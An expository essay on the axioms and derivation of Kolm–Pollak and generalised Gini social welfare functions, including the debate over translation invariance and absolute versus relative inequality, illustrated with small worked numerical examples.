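# Kolm–Pollak and generalised Gini welfare functions: their axioms, derivations and fairness trade-offs

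## Ranking distributions of well-being: the basic concepts

A social welfare function assigns a single score to a distribution of well-being, given as a list of numbers, one for each person in a society. Economists use these functions to compare tax schedules, health programmes and climate policies, which nearly always help some people and hurt others. The Kolm–Pollak and generalised Gini families both give extra weight to worse-off people, and in both, adding the same amount to everyone's well-being in two distributions leaves their ranking unchanged. In the Kolm–Pollak family, a person's weight depends on the distances between people's levels of well-being, whereas in the generalised Gini family it depends on the person's position in the order from worst-off to best-off.

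Both families were developed between 1969 and the early 1980s, largely in work on measuring inequality. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim, 2022) traces the name Kolm–Pollak to a 1969 chapter by Serge-Christophe Kolm, now a foundational work on inequality measurement, and a 1971 article in which Robert Pollak discussed the same formula. *A Theoretical Treatment of Indices of Absolute Inequality* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1980) developed the theory of inequality measures that do not change when everyone's income rises by the same amount, and *Generalized Gini Inequality Indices* (Weymark, 1981) set out the rank-weighted family.

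### What the lists contain

An analyst describes each possible outcome of a policy by every person's income, health, leisure and whatever else affects their life. The analyst then reduces each person's situation to one number, their level of well-being, so that an outcome becomes a list of numbers. A social welfare ordering ranks these lists. It is complete, meaning that of any two lists either one is better or they are equally good, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A social welfare function is a formula whose scores reproduce such an ordering, though some orderings have no such formula. Here u_i is the level of person i among n people, and u_(1) ≤ … ≤ u_(n) are the same levels sorted from the worst-off person to the best-off.

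Deciding what the numbers measure is a separate step. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, use income, but say their analysis also applies to any index that is comparable between people and whose differences are meaningful, such as income adjusted for non-market aspects of quality of life. Health economists often rank only distributions of expected lifetime health. Adler and Norheim give a partly institutional reason for this, which is that a health service has a limited budget and is responsible for improving health, a narrower task than improving well-being. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, prefer the neutral phrase "individual evaluation functions", which can also cover life expectancy or a person's set of opportunities.

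The choice between incomes and well-being as inputs affects what a welfare function's inequality aversion means. If well-being rises with income, but by less and less as income grows, a plain sum of well-being already favours moving income from rich to poor, without any special concern for equality. An evaluator who also dislikes unequal well-being has a second reason to favour such transfers, and a function applied directly to incomes has to reflect both reasons. The same degree of inequality aversion may therefore be modest when applied to incomes but severe when applied to well-being.

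The running example compares two distributions among the same three people, A = (1, 5, 9) and B = (3, 4, 5). The mean is 5 in A and 4 in B, while the worst-off person has 1 in A and 3 in B. Going from A to B, one person gains 2 and the other two lose 1 and 4, so the total falls by 3. Whether B is nonetheless better depends on how much inequality matters. Fleurbaey and Zambrano note that experimenters who study attitudes to inequality give respondents much the same choice, between a more equal distribution with a lower average and a less equal one with a higher average.

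### The axioms

An axiom is a condition that a ranking may or may not meet. Under *anonymity*, only the levels matter, not who has them, so (1, 5, 9) and (9, 1, 5) are equally good.

Under the strong *Pareto* condition, a distribution is better if nobody has less and at least one person has more, so (1, 5, 10) is better than (1, 5, 9). Ranking (1, 1, 1) above (1, 5, 9) for the sake of equality would violate this condition. Weak Pareto applies only when everyone gains, as in a move from (1, 5, 9) to (2, 6, 10). D'Aspremont and Gevers call the weak version less controversial and report that most economists accept the strong one.

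Anonymity and strong Pareto together presuppose that well-being numbers are comparable between people. Suppose instead that each person's numbers recorded only that person's own ordering of outcomes. An analyst could then stretch one person's scale and leave everyone else's alone without affecting how distributions are ranked. By anonymity, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally good. Relabelling the first person's level 2 as 3 preserves that person's ordering, so the resulting lists, (1, 2) and (3, 1), should still be equally good. By anonymity again, (3, 1) is as good as (1, 3), so (1, 2) must be as good as (1, 3). This contradicts strong Pareto, by which (1, 3) is better. D'Aspremont (1994), in *Welfarism and Interpersonal Comparisons*, presents the general result as a form of the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Anyone who uses a Kolm–Pollak or generalised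 Gini function therefore accepts comparisons between people.

The *Pigou–Dalton principle*, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, holds that a distribution gets better when a transfer takes well-being from one person and gives it to someone who has less, provided that nothing is lost and the giver does not end up below the recipient. Moving 2 units from the best-off to the worst-off person in A gives (3, 5, 7), which is therefore better than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) uses this strict version. Some authors, including d'Aspremont and Gevers, use a weaker one, which requires only that such a transfer not make things worse. Utilitarianism satisfies only the weaker version, because it treats a lossless transfer of well-being as neither good nor bad.

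These axioms do not yet decide between A and B. Moving 1 unit from the middle person in A to the worst-off, and then 1 unit from the best-off to the worst-off, gives (3, 4, 8). This is better than A by Pigou–Dalton and better than B by strong Pareto, since the best-off person has 8 where B has 5. But knowing that A and B are both worse than (3, 4, 8) does not settle which of them is worse. Going from A to B involves two equalising transfers and a loss of 3 units for the best-off person, so people who disagree about how to rank A and B disagree about whether the transfers are worth the loss.

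Under *continuity*, sufficiently small changes in levels cannot overturn a strict ranking. If (2, 6) is better than (1, 9), then (2 − ε, 6 − ε) must also be better than (1, 9) when ε is small enough. D'Aspremont and Gevers motivate this by arguing that a slight error in measuring someone's level should have a limited effect on the result.

*Full separability* says that people whose levels are the same in both distributions have no effect on how the two rank. Suppose (4, 4, 5) is better than (2, 7, 5). The third person has 5 in both, so replacing that 5 with any other level in both distributions must leave the ranking unchanged, and (4, 4, 100) must be better than (2, 7, 100). This is very convenient for policy analysts. Adler and Norheim point out that analysts can ignore everyone a policy leaves unaffected, and d'Aspremont and Gevers that the exact boundary of the population matters little,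 provided it includes everyone with an interest. But someone who thinks it matters in itself how people stand relative to one another has a reason to reject the axiom, since changing the third person's level changes those relations. The axiom also distinguishes the two families, since the Kolm–Pollak functions satisfy it and the generalised Gini functions in general do not.

### Utilitarianism, maximin and leximin

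Both families lie within the range set by three familiar rules. *Utilitarianism* ranks distributions by their sum or, when the number of people is fixed, by their mean. A has a sum of 15 and B has 12, so A is better. *Maximin* ranks distributions by how much the worst-off person has. That person has 1 in A and 3 in B, so B is better. *Leximin* is maximin with ties broken by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The distributions (1, 5, 9) and (1, 6, 7) tie under maximin, but leximin ranks (1, 6, 7) higher because its second worst-off person has 6 rather than 5.

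Maximin and leximin owe much of their fame to the philosopher John Rawls. However, he applied his "difference principle" to an index of primary goods (things that every rational person presumably wants) and gave it lower priority than a principle of equal liberty.

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Pigou–Dalton (strict) | Continuity | Full separability | Better of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | yes | no | yes | yes | A |
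| Maximin | no, weak only | no | yes | no | B |
| Leximin | yes | yes | no | yes | B |

All three rules satisfy anonymity, but maximin and leximin fail other axioms in the table. Maximin violates strong Pareto because it is indifferent between (1, 5, 9) and (1, 5, 10), and Pigou–Dalton because it is indifferent between (1, 5, 9) and (1, 6, 8). It also violates separability, because the worst-off person can be someone whose well-being is the same in both distributions. For example, (1, 5, 0) and (2, 3, 0) tie at 0, but if the third person's level rises to 10, (2, 3, 10) is better than (1, 5, 10). Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 9) for every ε > 0, but ranks (1, 9) above (1, 2).

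In Adler and Norheim's terms, utilitarianism gives zero priority to the worse-off and leximin gives them absolute priority. Both extremes have uncomfortable implications. Under utilitarianism, (0, 5, 10.1) is better than (1, 5, 9) because the best-off person gains slightly more than the worst-off person loses. Under leximin, (1.01, 1.01, 1.01) is better than (1, 5, 9), so a gain of a hundredth for one person outweighs losses of nearly 4 and nearly 8 for the others, and would still do so if those losses were a thousand times larger. The Kolm–Pollak and generalised Gini functions are of interest mostly because they can give the worse-off a degree of priority between these extremes.

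### The equally distributed equivalent

It helps to express how much inequality matters under a given ordering in the same units as the levels themselves. The *equally distributed equivalent*, ξ, of a distribution with mean μ is the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. The British economist Anthony Atkinson built his measure of inequality on this idea in 1970. Aaberge and colleagues (2017), in a tribute to him, recall that Kolm had independently published similar ideas the year before. According to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), the great value of Atkinson's analysis is that it rests on explicit value judgements. The equally distributed equivalent of a distribution depends on which welfare function the evaluator adopts.

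Take an evaluator who adds up the square roots of people's levels, which makes a unit worth more to someone at 1 than to someone at 9. The square roots in A are 1, 2.24 and 3, and their average is 2.08. A person with a square root of 2.08 has a level of 4.32, so three people at 4.32 would be as good as A, and ξ is 4.32. An evaluator who adds up logarithms instead is more averse to inequality, and for that evaluator ξ is the geometric mean, the cube root of 1 × 5 × 9, or 3.56. (Both rules belong to the Atkinson family, the separable functions whose rankings do not change when all levels are multiplied by the same positive number.)

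| Rule | ξ of A | Gap μ − ξ in A | ξ of B | Gap μ − ξ in B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 4.32 | 0.68 | 3.96 | 0.04 | A |
| Sum of logarithms | 3.56 | 1.44 | 3.91 | 0.09 | B |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | B |

The distribution with the higher ξ is always better, so ξ is itself a social welfare function. The gap between μ and ξ is the welfare lost to inequality, in units per person. With logarithms, the 15 units in A give the same welfare as 10.67 units shared equally, so the total loss is 4.33 units, or 28.9 percent. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, applies the same calculation, also with the geometric mean, to another income distribution and reports a loss of 16.2 percent.

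The gap also helps explain the choice between A and B. Moving from A to B lowers the mean by 1. It also narrows the gap by 0.64 with square roots, which is too little to make up for the lower mean, and by 1.36 with logarithms, which is enough.

Any ordering that satisfies continuity and weak Pareto has an equally distributed equivalent for every distribution. Leximin, which is not continuous, has none for A, because everyone at 1 is worse than A and everyone at any level above 1 is better. If an ordering satisfies continuity, weak Pareto and the strict Pigou–Dalton principle, ξ is below μ whenever levels are unequal.

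An evaluator can also start with a measure of inequality and subtract it from the mean to obtain a welfare function, although an ill-chosen measure may break the Pareto conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general theorem that any ranking satisfying the Pareto conditions, anonymity, strict Pigou–Dalton and continuity can be written as total well-being minus some inequality term. Someone who uses such a ranking need not think inequality bad in itself, since the same ranking may come from the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is.

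Two natural measures of the loss from inequality are the proportional shortfall, 1 − ξ/μ, which Atkinson chose, and the difference, μ − ξ. *Tax Salience* (2026) proves that ξ/μ, the complement of the proportional shortfall, is the only measure of equality that equals 1 under perfect equality and, when multiplied by the mean, ranks distributions exactly as welfare does. With logarithms, doubling everyone's level in A leaves the proportional shortfall at 28.9 percent and doubles the difference from 1.44 to 2.89. Adding 10 to everyone's level, which gives (11, 15, 19), shrinks the difference to 0.36, even though the gaps between people are unchanged.

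A measure of inequality is *relative* if it is unchanged when everyone's level changes by the same proportion, and *absolute* if it is unchanged when everyone's level changes by the same amount. Most researchers adopt the relative concept, according to *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*. The Kolm–Pollak and generalised Gini functions use the absolute concept. Their rankings are translation invariant, so adding 10 to everyone's level raises ξ by exactly 10 and leaves the difference μ − ξ unchanged.

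## Translation invariance: what it says and how it is justified

### The axiom

Write u + c for the distribution in which everyone has c more than in u. A social welfare ordering is *translation invariant* if, for all distributions u and v and every number c, positive or negative,

u is at least as good as v if and only if u + c is at least as good as v + c.

Under translation invariance, adding 10 to everyone's welfare cannot change how two distributions are ranked. If A = (1, 5, 9) is better than B = (3, 4, 5), then (11, 15, 19) must be better than (13, 14, 15), and the reverse must hold if B is better. The axiom does not settle which of the two is better, since utilitarianism ranks A higher, maximin ranks B higher, and both are translation invariant.

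For an ordering that satisfies continuity and weak Pareto, the axiom holds if and only if the equally distributed equivalent ξ rises by exactly c whenever everyone gains c. By definition, u is as good as the distribution where everyone has ξ(u). Translation invariance then implies that u + c is as good as the distribution where everyone has ξ(u) + c. Under weak Pareto, a higher equal level is always better than a lower one, so only one equal distribution can be as good as u + c. Hence ξ(u + c) = ξ(u) + c. Conversely, if ξ has this property, adding c to everyone's level in two distributions raises both values of ξ by c, so their ranking does not change.

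Fleurbaey and Zambrano state translation invariance for the Kolm–Pollak functions and pair it with *scale invariance*, the corresponding property of the Atkinson functions. Under scale invariance, multiplying everyone's level by a positive number multiplies ξ by the same number.

The geometric mean, an Atkinson function, violates translation invariance. It ranks B above A, with equivalents of 3.91 and 3.56. Adding 10 to everyone's level reverses the ranking. A becomes (11, 15, 19), with an equivalent of 14.64, and B becomes (13, 14, 15), with an equivalent of 13.98. Adding only 1 gives (2, 6, 10) and (4, 5, 6), which tie because both have a product of 120, and any larger addition puts A ahead.

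The reversal happens because the geometric mean responds to ratios. Both distributions contain a 5, so the choice is whether to raise someone from 1 to 3 while lowering someone else from 9 to 4. Tripling a level of 1 outweighs dividing a level of 9 by 2.25. When everyone has 10 more, the gain from 11 to 13 is 18 percent and the loss from 19 to 14 is 26 percent, so the loss outweighs the gain. Whether this is a defect of the geometric mean depends on the reasons for accepting the axiom. Its defenders have offered two, one about measurement and one about justice.

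### An arbitrary zero point

The Celsius and Kelvin scales give the same temperature differences but place zero at different points. Suppose well-being is similar, so that analysts have a common unit for everyone but no fact determines which life counts as zero. Then (1, 5, 9) and (11, 15, 19) could be two records of the same lives, and a ranking that depended on which record the analyst used would be arbitrary.

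In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers make this precise by asking which statements about the numbers are meaningful. Here the meaningful statements give the exact difference between any two levels, whether they belong to the same person or to different people. Two tables of numbers agree on all these differences only if one table is the other plus a constant. If one entry changes by a from the first table to the second, every other entry must also change by a, because its difference from that entry is the same in both tables. An ordering that uses only meaningful statements must therefore be the same for both tables.

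Other assumptions about what is arbitrary lead to other axioms:

| What is arbitrary | Changes that must not affect the ranking | What the numbers still convey |
|---|---|---|
| The common zero | adding the same c to every level | the size of any difference between levels |
| The common unit | multiplying every level by the same b > 0 | the ratio of any two levels |
| The common zero and the common unit | both of these | the ratio of any two differences |
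| Each person's own zero | adding a separate amount a_i for each person | the size of each person's gains and losses |

This argument for translation invariance supports the Kolm–Pollak family only if the zero of the well-being scale is arbitrary and the unit is not. If the unit is arbitrary too, the ranking must be invariant to changes in both. The generalised Gini functions meet this requirement because they are weighted sums of ordered levels. The Kolm–Pollak functions do not, because their parameter κ is defined per unit of well-being, so a ranking made with a fixed κ can change when the unit does.

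The unit of welfare seems at least as arbitrary as the zero. Amartya Sen wrote in 1977 that personal welfare has no natural unit. One candidate is the smallest improvement a person can notice, but using it means assuming that a barely noticeable improvement is worth the same to everybody.

Some inputs, however, have a natural zero. A person with no income has zero income in any currency, and lifetime health is naturally zero for a life of no length. D'Aspremont and Gevers give income distribution as a case where zero is naturally the lowest possible level, and add that an analyst might use the worst conceivable outcome as an origin. For such inputs, the thermometer comparison does not support translation invariance and may favour scale invariance.

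### A separate zero for each person

The condition in the last row of the table resembles translation invariance but is far stronger. It requires the ranking of two distributions to stay the same when we add, for example, 8 to one person's level and 2 to another's in both distributions. Someone might accept this if they believe that gains and losses can be compared between people but levels cannot. They could then say that Ana gains more than Ben loses, but not that Ana is worse off than Ben.

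Combined with anonymity and weak Pareto, this axiom leaves only utilitarianism. The argument goes back to *Games Against Nature* (1951), where John Milnor studied rules for choosing under uncertainty. The entries in his lists are payoffs in different states of the world. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, adapted the argument to lists of people's levels. They assumed strong Pareto, but weak Pareto is enough.

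Take two lists with the same sum and sort each from lowest to highest, which by anonymity does not affect how good they are. At each position, subtract the smaller of the two numbers from both. The axiom permits this because the amount subtracted can differ between positions. Each position now has a zero in one list and a zero or positive number in the other, and the sums are still equal. Repeat the sorting and subtracting. Until both lists are all zeros, each has a positive number in last place after sorting, so each further round creates at least one new zero and removes none. After finitely many rounds both lists are all zeros, and are therefore equally good. No step affected how the lists compare, so the original lists were equally good too.

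If the sums differ, we can add the difference between the means to everyone in the list with the lower sum. The two sums are then equal, so the raised list is as good as the other one by the argument just given. By weak Pareto, the raised list is also better than it was before the addition. So the list with the higher sum is better.

A and B illustrate this. B's mean is 1 lower than A's, so we raise B to (4, 5, 6), which has the same mean as A. Subtracting 1, 5 and 6 from the three positions of (1, 5, 9) and (4, 5, 6) leaves (0, 0, 3) and (3, 0, 0). These are the same list in a different order, so A is as good as (4, 5, 6) and therefore better than B. Translation invariance only allows subtracting the same amount from everybody. Subtracting 1 gives (0, 4, 8) and (3, 4, 5), and the reduction stops there because the gaps between people remain.

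Allowing a different constant to be added to each person's level makes priority for the worse-off impossible, because it removes any fact about who is worse off. Adding 8 to the first person's level in A and subtracting 8 from the third's turns (1, 5, 9) into (9, 5, 1). D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledged in 1977 that a lack of concern for how utility is distributed is built into the axiom. The informational case for the two families therefore depends on a fairly specific view of measurement, in which the zero may be arbitrary but must be the same for everyone.

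### Moving the zero and improving lives

Even granting that view, the informational argument may prove less than it seems to. A and B can become (11, 15, 19) and (13, 14, 15) either because the analyst moves the zero of the scale down by 10, which leaves everyone's life as it was, or because everyone's life improves by 10 units. An arbitrary zero gives a reason to ignore only the first kind of change. But translation invariance covers both, because the ordering ranks lists of numbers and both changes produce the same lists.

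Sen pointed out the same ambiguity when well-being numbers are doubled. He wrote that invariance is reasonable if the unit of measurement has been halved, but "quite a restriction" if everyone has become better off. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, built an example on his remark. Two outcomes x and y give two people (40, 70) and (50, 50), and an evaluator prefers x for its higher total. Then everyone's well-being falls by half, to (20, 35) in x and (25, 25) in y. The evaluator now prefers y, because someone has fallen below a threshold under which the worst-off take priority. Finally, the analyst halves the unit, so the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50). This doesn't change anyone's well-being, so y should still be better, even though the evaluator originally ranked (40, 70) above (50, 50).

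Morreau and Weymark fault the standard framework for using the same ordering of lists of numbers for every scale. They let the ordering depend on the scale as well as the numbers, and they apply invariance axioms only when just the scale has changed.

Their proposal also answers the thermometer argument against the geometric mean. Someone who uses the geometric mean and learns that the zero has moved down by 10 can subtract 10 from every number before calculating, so A and B get 3.56 and 3.91 on either scale. They treat the zero as a convention, but their ranking still changes when everyone really gains 10.

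Defenders of translation invariance can reply that, to subtract the right number, the evaluator must identify a particular level of well-being, such as bare subsistence or a life only just worth living. This level would have to be identifiable on any scale, as the freezing point of water is on any thermometer. If there is such a level and it matters how far above it people are, then translation invariance is wrong about real gains, even if the scale's zero is conventional. If there is no such level, defenders can fairly ask why the choice between A and B should depend on how far people are from a point with no significance. I think this is an ethical dispute that no theory of measurement will settle.

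### Kolm's case for absolute gaps

Kolm argues from how people judge inequality, not from scales. In 1976 he recalled how French workers reacted to the Grenelle agreements, which followed the general strike of 1968 and, in his account, raised all pay by 13 percent. Every ratio between wages stayed the same, yet many lower-paid workers felt cheated and thought that inequality had grown. A 13 percent raise gives 130 francs to someone earning 1,000 francs a month and 650 to someone earning 5,000.

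Kolm concluded that the usual measures of inequality carry a political judgement. He called relative measures "rightist" and proposed absolute ones, which he called "leftist". Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, illustrates the objection to relative measures with the incomes (1, 50) and (2, 100). A relative measure rates both distributions as equally unequal, although the gap between the two people doubles from 49 to 98.

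The choice between relative and absolute measures can reverse an empirical conclusion. According to *Perceived Equitability and Labor Participation*, Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues found in 2016 that global inequality had fallen sharply in recent decades by relative measures but risen by absolute ones.

Relative measures are appealing partly because they do not depend on the currency. Subramanian replies that a weaker condition, which Buhong Zheng proposed in 2007, may be enough. Under this condition, a change of currency can alter the measured values but not which of two distributions is more unequal. The standard deviation, an absolute measure, satisfies it.

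Subramanian is also dissatisfied with the absolute view. Under it, incomes of 1 million and 2 million are exactly as unequal as incomes of 0 and 1 million, although the first pair are both millionaires and one of the second pair is destitute. The example also shows that "leftist" is a fair label for this view only while incomes are growing, since taking 1 million from each person in the first pair would not change absolute inequality but would leave one of them with no income.

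He also sees a logical problem. On the absolute view, the incomes (0, 1) are as unequal as (99, 100), which is almost the same as the perfectly equal (100, 100), so a distribution in which one person has everything counts as nearly equal. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the absolute view implies only that having everything is a small advantage when there is one unit to share. The standard deviation, for example, is continuous and assigns 0.5 to both (0, 1) and (99, 100), and 0 to (100, 100).

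In *Are our inequality indicators biased?*, the economist Guillaume Allègre defends a position to the right of Kolm's rightists. He imagines incomes of 500 and 1,000 euros that both grow tenfold. The ratio is unchanged and the gap is ten times as large, but he thinks inequality may have fallen, because someone on 500 euros is in dire poverty and someone on 1,000 is at the poverty line, whereas people on 5,000 and 10,000 euros live in much the same way.

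These examples are all about money, so they bear less directly on an axiom about well-being. If an extra euro matters less to the rich, the gap in well-being between a destitute person and a millionaire is much larger than the gap between two millionaires, and translation invariance applied to well-being does not equate the two gaps. Allègre's argument is about ways of life, so it challenges absolute measures of income but not absolute measures of well-being. Kolm's wage example has the same limitation, since workers who resent unequal raises in francs may have no view about equal raises in well-being.

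An evaluator can consistently hold the relative view of income and the absolute view of well-being. If a person's well-being is the natural logarithm of their income, for example, doubling everyone's income adds the same amount, about 0.69, to everyone's well-being.

Kolm also described a "centrist" position, on which inequality rises when all incomes grow in the same proportion and falls when they grow by the same amount. Subramanian recommends a measure of this kind that Manfred Krtscha proposed in 1994. Krtscha imagined handing out growth one rupee at a time, with half of each rupee divided in proportion to current incomes and the other half divided equally, and required that inequality stay the same throughout. Starting from (100, 300), the poorer person gets 0.375 of the first rupee and the richer person 0.625. The result is the variance divided by the mean, which equals the product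 of a relative measure (the coefficient of variation) and an absolute one (the standard deviation). It is 2.13 for A, rises to 4.27 when everyone's level doubles, and falls to 0.71 when everyone gains 10.

### Which distributions are equally unequal

In *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* (1997), Udo Ebert worked out, for a large class of cases, how many views there are of the kind Kolm labelled. He identified each concept of inequality with the set of income changes that leave inequality unchanged. Each change takes an income x to ax + b, with the same a > 0 and b for everyone, and a single continuously varying parameter generates the whole set. This parameter is the multiplier for the relative concept and the added amount for the absolute concept.

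Ebert's main requirement is that "equally unequal" be an equivalence relation. Every distribution must be as unequal as itself. If X is as unequal as Y, then Y must be as unequal as X. If X is as unequal as Y and Y is as unequal as Z, then X must be as unequal as Z. The set of changes must therefore include the change that does nothing, the reverse of every change, and the result of making any two changes in succession.

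Very few sets meet these conditions. Ebert proves this with functional equations, but a shorter argument conveys the idea. Because the set has one continuous parameter, any two changes give the same result in either order. Suppose that the set contains a change T with a ≠ 1. Then T leaves exactly one income level unchanged, d = b/(1 − a). Let S be any other change in the set. Since T leaves d unchanged, applying T and then S to d gives S(d). Applying S and then T must give the same result, so T also leaves S(d) unchanged. But d is the only level that T leaves unchanged, so S(d) = d. Every change in the set therefore keeps d fixed and multiplies distances from it by some τ > 0, taking x to d + τ(x − d). If every change has a = 1, each one adds a constant, which gives the absolute concept.

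What remains is a choice of d, the level from which to measure proportions. Incomes must lie above it. The table gives, for each concept, the distribution with a mean of 10 that is exactly as unequal as A:

| Concept | Reference level d | As unequal as (1, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ("leftist") | none | (6, 10, 14) |
| Intermediate ("centrist") | below 0, here −5 | (4, 10, 16) |
| Relative ("rightist") | 0 | (2, 10, 18) |
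| Ultra-rightist | above 0, here 0.5 | (1.56, 10, 18.44) |

The lower d is, the closer the concept is to the absolute one. Krtscha's measure is centrist but falls outside the classification, because the values of a and b that keep it constant depend on the mean of the initial distribution.

Ebert expected the ultra-rightist concepts to have few adherents. With d = 1,000, an increase from (2,000, 4,000) to (3,000, 7,000) leaves inequality unchanged, although the poorer person gains 50 percent and the richer person 75 percent. But Allègre's position has this structure, and he discusses a measure that fits it, the Gini coefficient of income above the subsistence minimum. If subsistence costs 250 euros, people on 500 and 1,000 euros have 250 and 750 to spare, a ratio of 3. If both incomes grow tenfold, they have 4,750 and 9,750 to spare, a ratio of about 2. Here d is the cost of subsistence,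 which is a much more natural idea than the label "ultra-rightist" suggests. Questionnaire studies have found some support for every concept in the table.

Someone who accepts the absolute concept of inequality need not accept translation invariance as an axiom about welfare. They may agree that (11, 15, 19) is exactly as unequal as (1, 5, 9), and still think that this much inequality is less bad when nobody is badly off. They could then prefer B to A but also prefer (11, 15, 19) to (13, 14, 15). Translation invariance also requires that removing a given amount of absolute inequality is worth the same sacrifice in average well-being, whatever the general level. Kolm's wage example does not support this further claim.

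A translation-invariant ranking does not commit anyone to the absolute concept of inequality either. Take a generalised Gini function with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives A an equally distributed equivalent of 3. The difference μ − ξ is 2, and the proportional shortfall 1 − ξ/μ is 0.4. Adding 10 to everyone's level leaves the difference unchanged, and doubling everyone's level leaves the proportional shortfall unchanged. Ebert shows more generally that welfare functions of this kind are compatible with all of his concepts, so a researcher can choose the weights first and the concept of inequality separately. Full separability removes this freedom, because the only fully separable orderings that fit the absolute concept, apart from utilitarianism, are the Kolm–Pollak ones, which have an exponential form.

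## From translation invariance to the Kolm–Pollak family

Suppose that a society has at least three people and that its social welfare ordering satisfies continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and full separability. If the ordering is also translation invariant and satisfies the strict Pigou–Dalton principle, then for some number κ above 0 it ranks distributions by

−[exp(−κu_1) + … + exp(−κu_n)],

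where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Conversely, every ordering of this form satisfies all six axioms. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, state a closely related theorem without its proof. The proof is worth following, because it shows what each axiom contributes.

### Separability turns the ranking into a sum

Any ordering that satisfies the first four axioms ranks distributions by a sum f(u_1) + … + f(u_n), with the same continuous, strictly increasing function f for everybody. This follows from a theorem in Debreu (1959), *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*. The additive form is a surprisingly strong conclusion, since separability requires only that unaffected people make no difference to the ranking. The main idea is to construct f from the ordering itself, using one person as a measuring rod for the others.

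Start with three people at 0 and lower the third to −1. Let x_1 be the level to which the first person must rise to make up for this, so that (x_1, 0, −1) is as good as (0, 0, 0). (If no rise is large enough, start with a smaller drop.) By separability, x_1 does not depend on the second person's level, and by anonymity the second person would have to rise to the same x_1. Now find the level x_2 such that a rise from x_1 to x_2 again makes up for the third person's drop from 0 to −1, then x_3, and so on. The result is a ladder of levels 0, x_1, x_2, x_3, …

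Every step up this ladder has the same value. Suppose the first person is on rung k and the second is on rung m. If the third person drops from 0 to −1, raising the first person to rung k + 1 makes up for it, and so does raising the second person to rung m + 1. These two outcomes are equally good, and because the third person is at −1 in both, separability implies that they stay equally good whatever the third person has. So moving one person up a rung and another down a rung never makes a list better or worse, and lists with the same sum of rung numbers are equally good. If f(x_k) = k, the sum of the f-values ranks all lists on the ladder correctly. Smaller initial drops give finer ladders, and continuity extends the result to the levels in between.

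If extra well-being matters less when it goes to people who already have more, the rungs get further apart as well-being rises. For the Kolm–Pollak function with κ = 0.1, they lie at 0, 1.11, 2.36 and 3.79.

The construction needs a third person. With only two people, as Blackorby and Bossert note, separability adds nothing to strong Pareto, because if one person's level is the same in both lists, strong Pareto already ranks the lists by the other person's level. The rule that gives weight 2/3 to the worse-off of two people and 1/3 to the better-off satisfies strong Pareto, but no sum of f-values can reproduce its ranking. It ranks (0, 3) equal to (1, 1), and (1, 4) equal to (1.5, 3), so a sum would need f(0) + f(3) = 2f(1) and f(1) + f(4) = f(1.5) + f(3). Adding the two equations and cancelling gives f(0) + f(4) = f(1) + f(1.5), which would make (0, 4) and (1, 1.5) equally good, but the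 rule gives them scores of 1.33 and 1.17.

Debreu worked with a geometric version of the same idea. With the third person's level fixed, the other two people's levels can be plotted on the two axes of a graph. The graph then has three families of curves, made up of the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the curves that join equally good points. An additive ranking exists when stretching the axes can turn all three into families of parallel straight lines, and f is that stretch.

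### An equation for f

Adding a constant to f, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not affect the ranking, but any other change to f does. Translation invariance now narrows down f itself. The equally distributed equivalent ξ(u) is the level whose f-value is the average of everyone's f-values. Under translation invariance, ξ rises by exactly c when everyone gains c, so

f(ξ(u) + c) = (1/n) Σ f(u_i + c).

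The next step comes from Ebert's *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, which treats several concepts of inequality at once. Describe each person by s_i = f(u_i) instead of u_i, and let g(s) be the new f-value of someone who had f-value s and then gained c. The equation then says that g applied to the average of the s_i equals the average of the g(s_i). A continuous function with this property for all lists has a straight line as its graph, so g(s) = αs + β. The numbers α and β may depend on c, the size of the gain, but not on s, the person's starting point. Translating back to levels gives

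f(t + c) = α(c) f(t) + β(c), for every t and c.

Giving everyone c more therefore multiplies every f-value by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each, so the order of the sums does not change.

The square root does not have this property. The levels 0, 1 and 4 have evenly spaced square roots: 0, 1 and 2. After each level rises by 1, the square roots are 1, 1.41 and 2.24, which are not evenly spaced, so no α and β fit.

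### Only lines and exponentials are left

Since constants do not matter, choose f so that f(0) = 0. Setting t = 0 in the equation gives β(c) = f(c), and so

f(t + c) = α(c) f(t) + f(c).

The left-hand side stays the same when t and c change places, so the right-hand side must as well. Hence α(c) f(t) + f(c) = α(t) f(c) + f(t), which rearranges to

f(t) [α(c) − 1] = f(c) [α(t) − 1].

If α(c) = 1 for every c, then f(t + c) = f(t) + f(c), and the only continuous functions with this property are the multiples of t. Since f is increasing, it is a positive multiple of t, so the sum of the f-values ranks distributions as the sum of the levels does, which is utilitarianism.

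Suppose instead that α(c) differs from 1 for some c. Dividing by α(c) − 1 gives f(t) = K[α(t) − 1] for a constant K, which is not zero because f(c) is not zero. Substituting this into the equation for f(t + c) and cancelling leaves α(t + c) = α(t) α(c). A positive continuous function that turns sums into products is an exponential, so α(t) = exp(λt) for some λ other than 0, and

f(t) = K[exp(λt) − 1].

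For f to be increasing, K and λ must have the same sign. The ordering ranks distributions by Σ exp(λu_i) if both are positive, and by −Σ exp(−κu_i), where κ = −λ, if both are negative.

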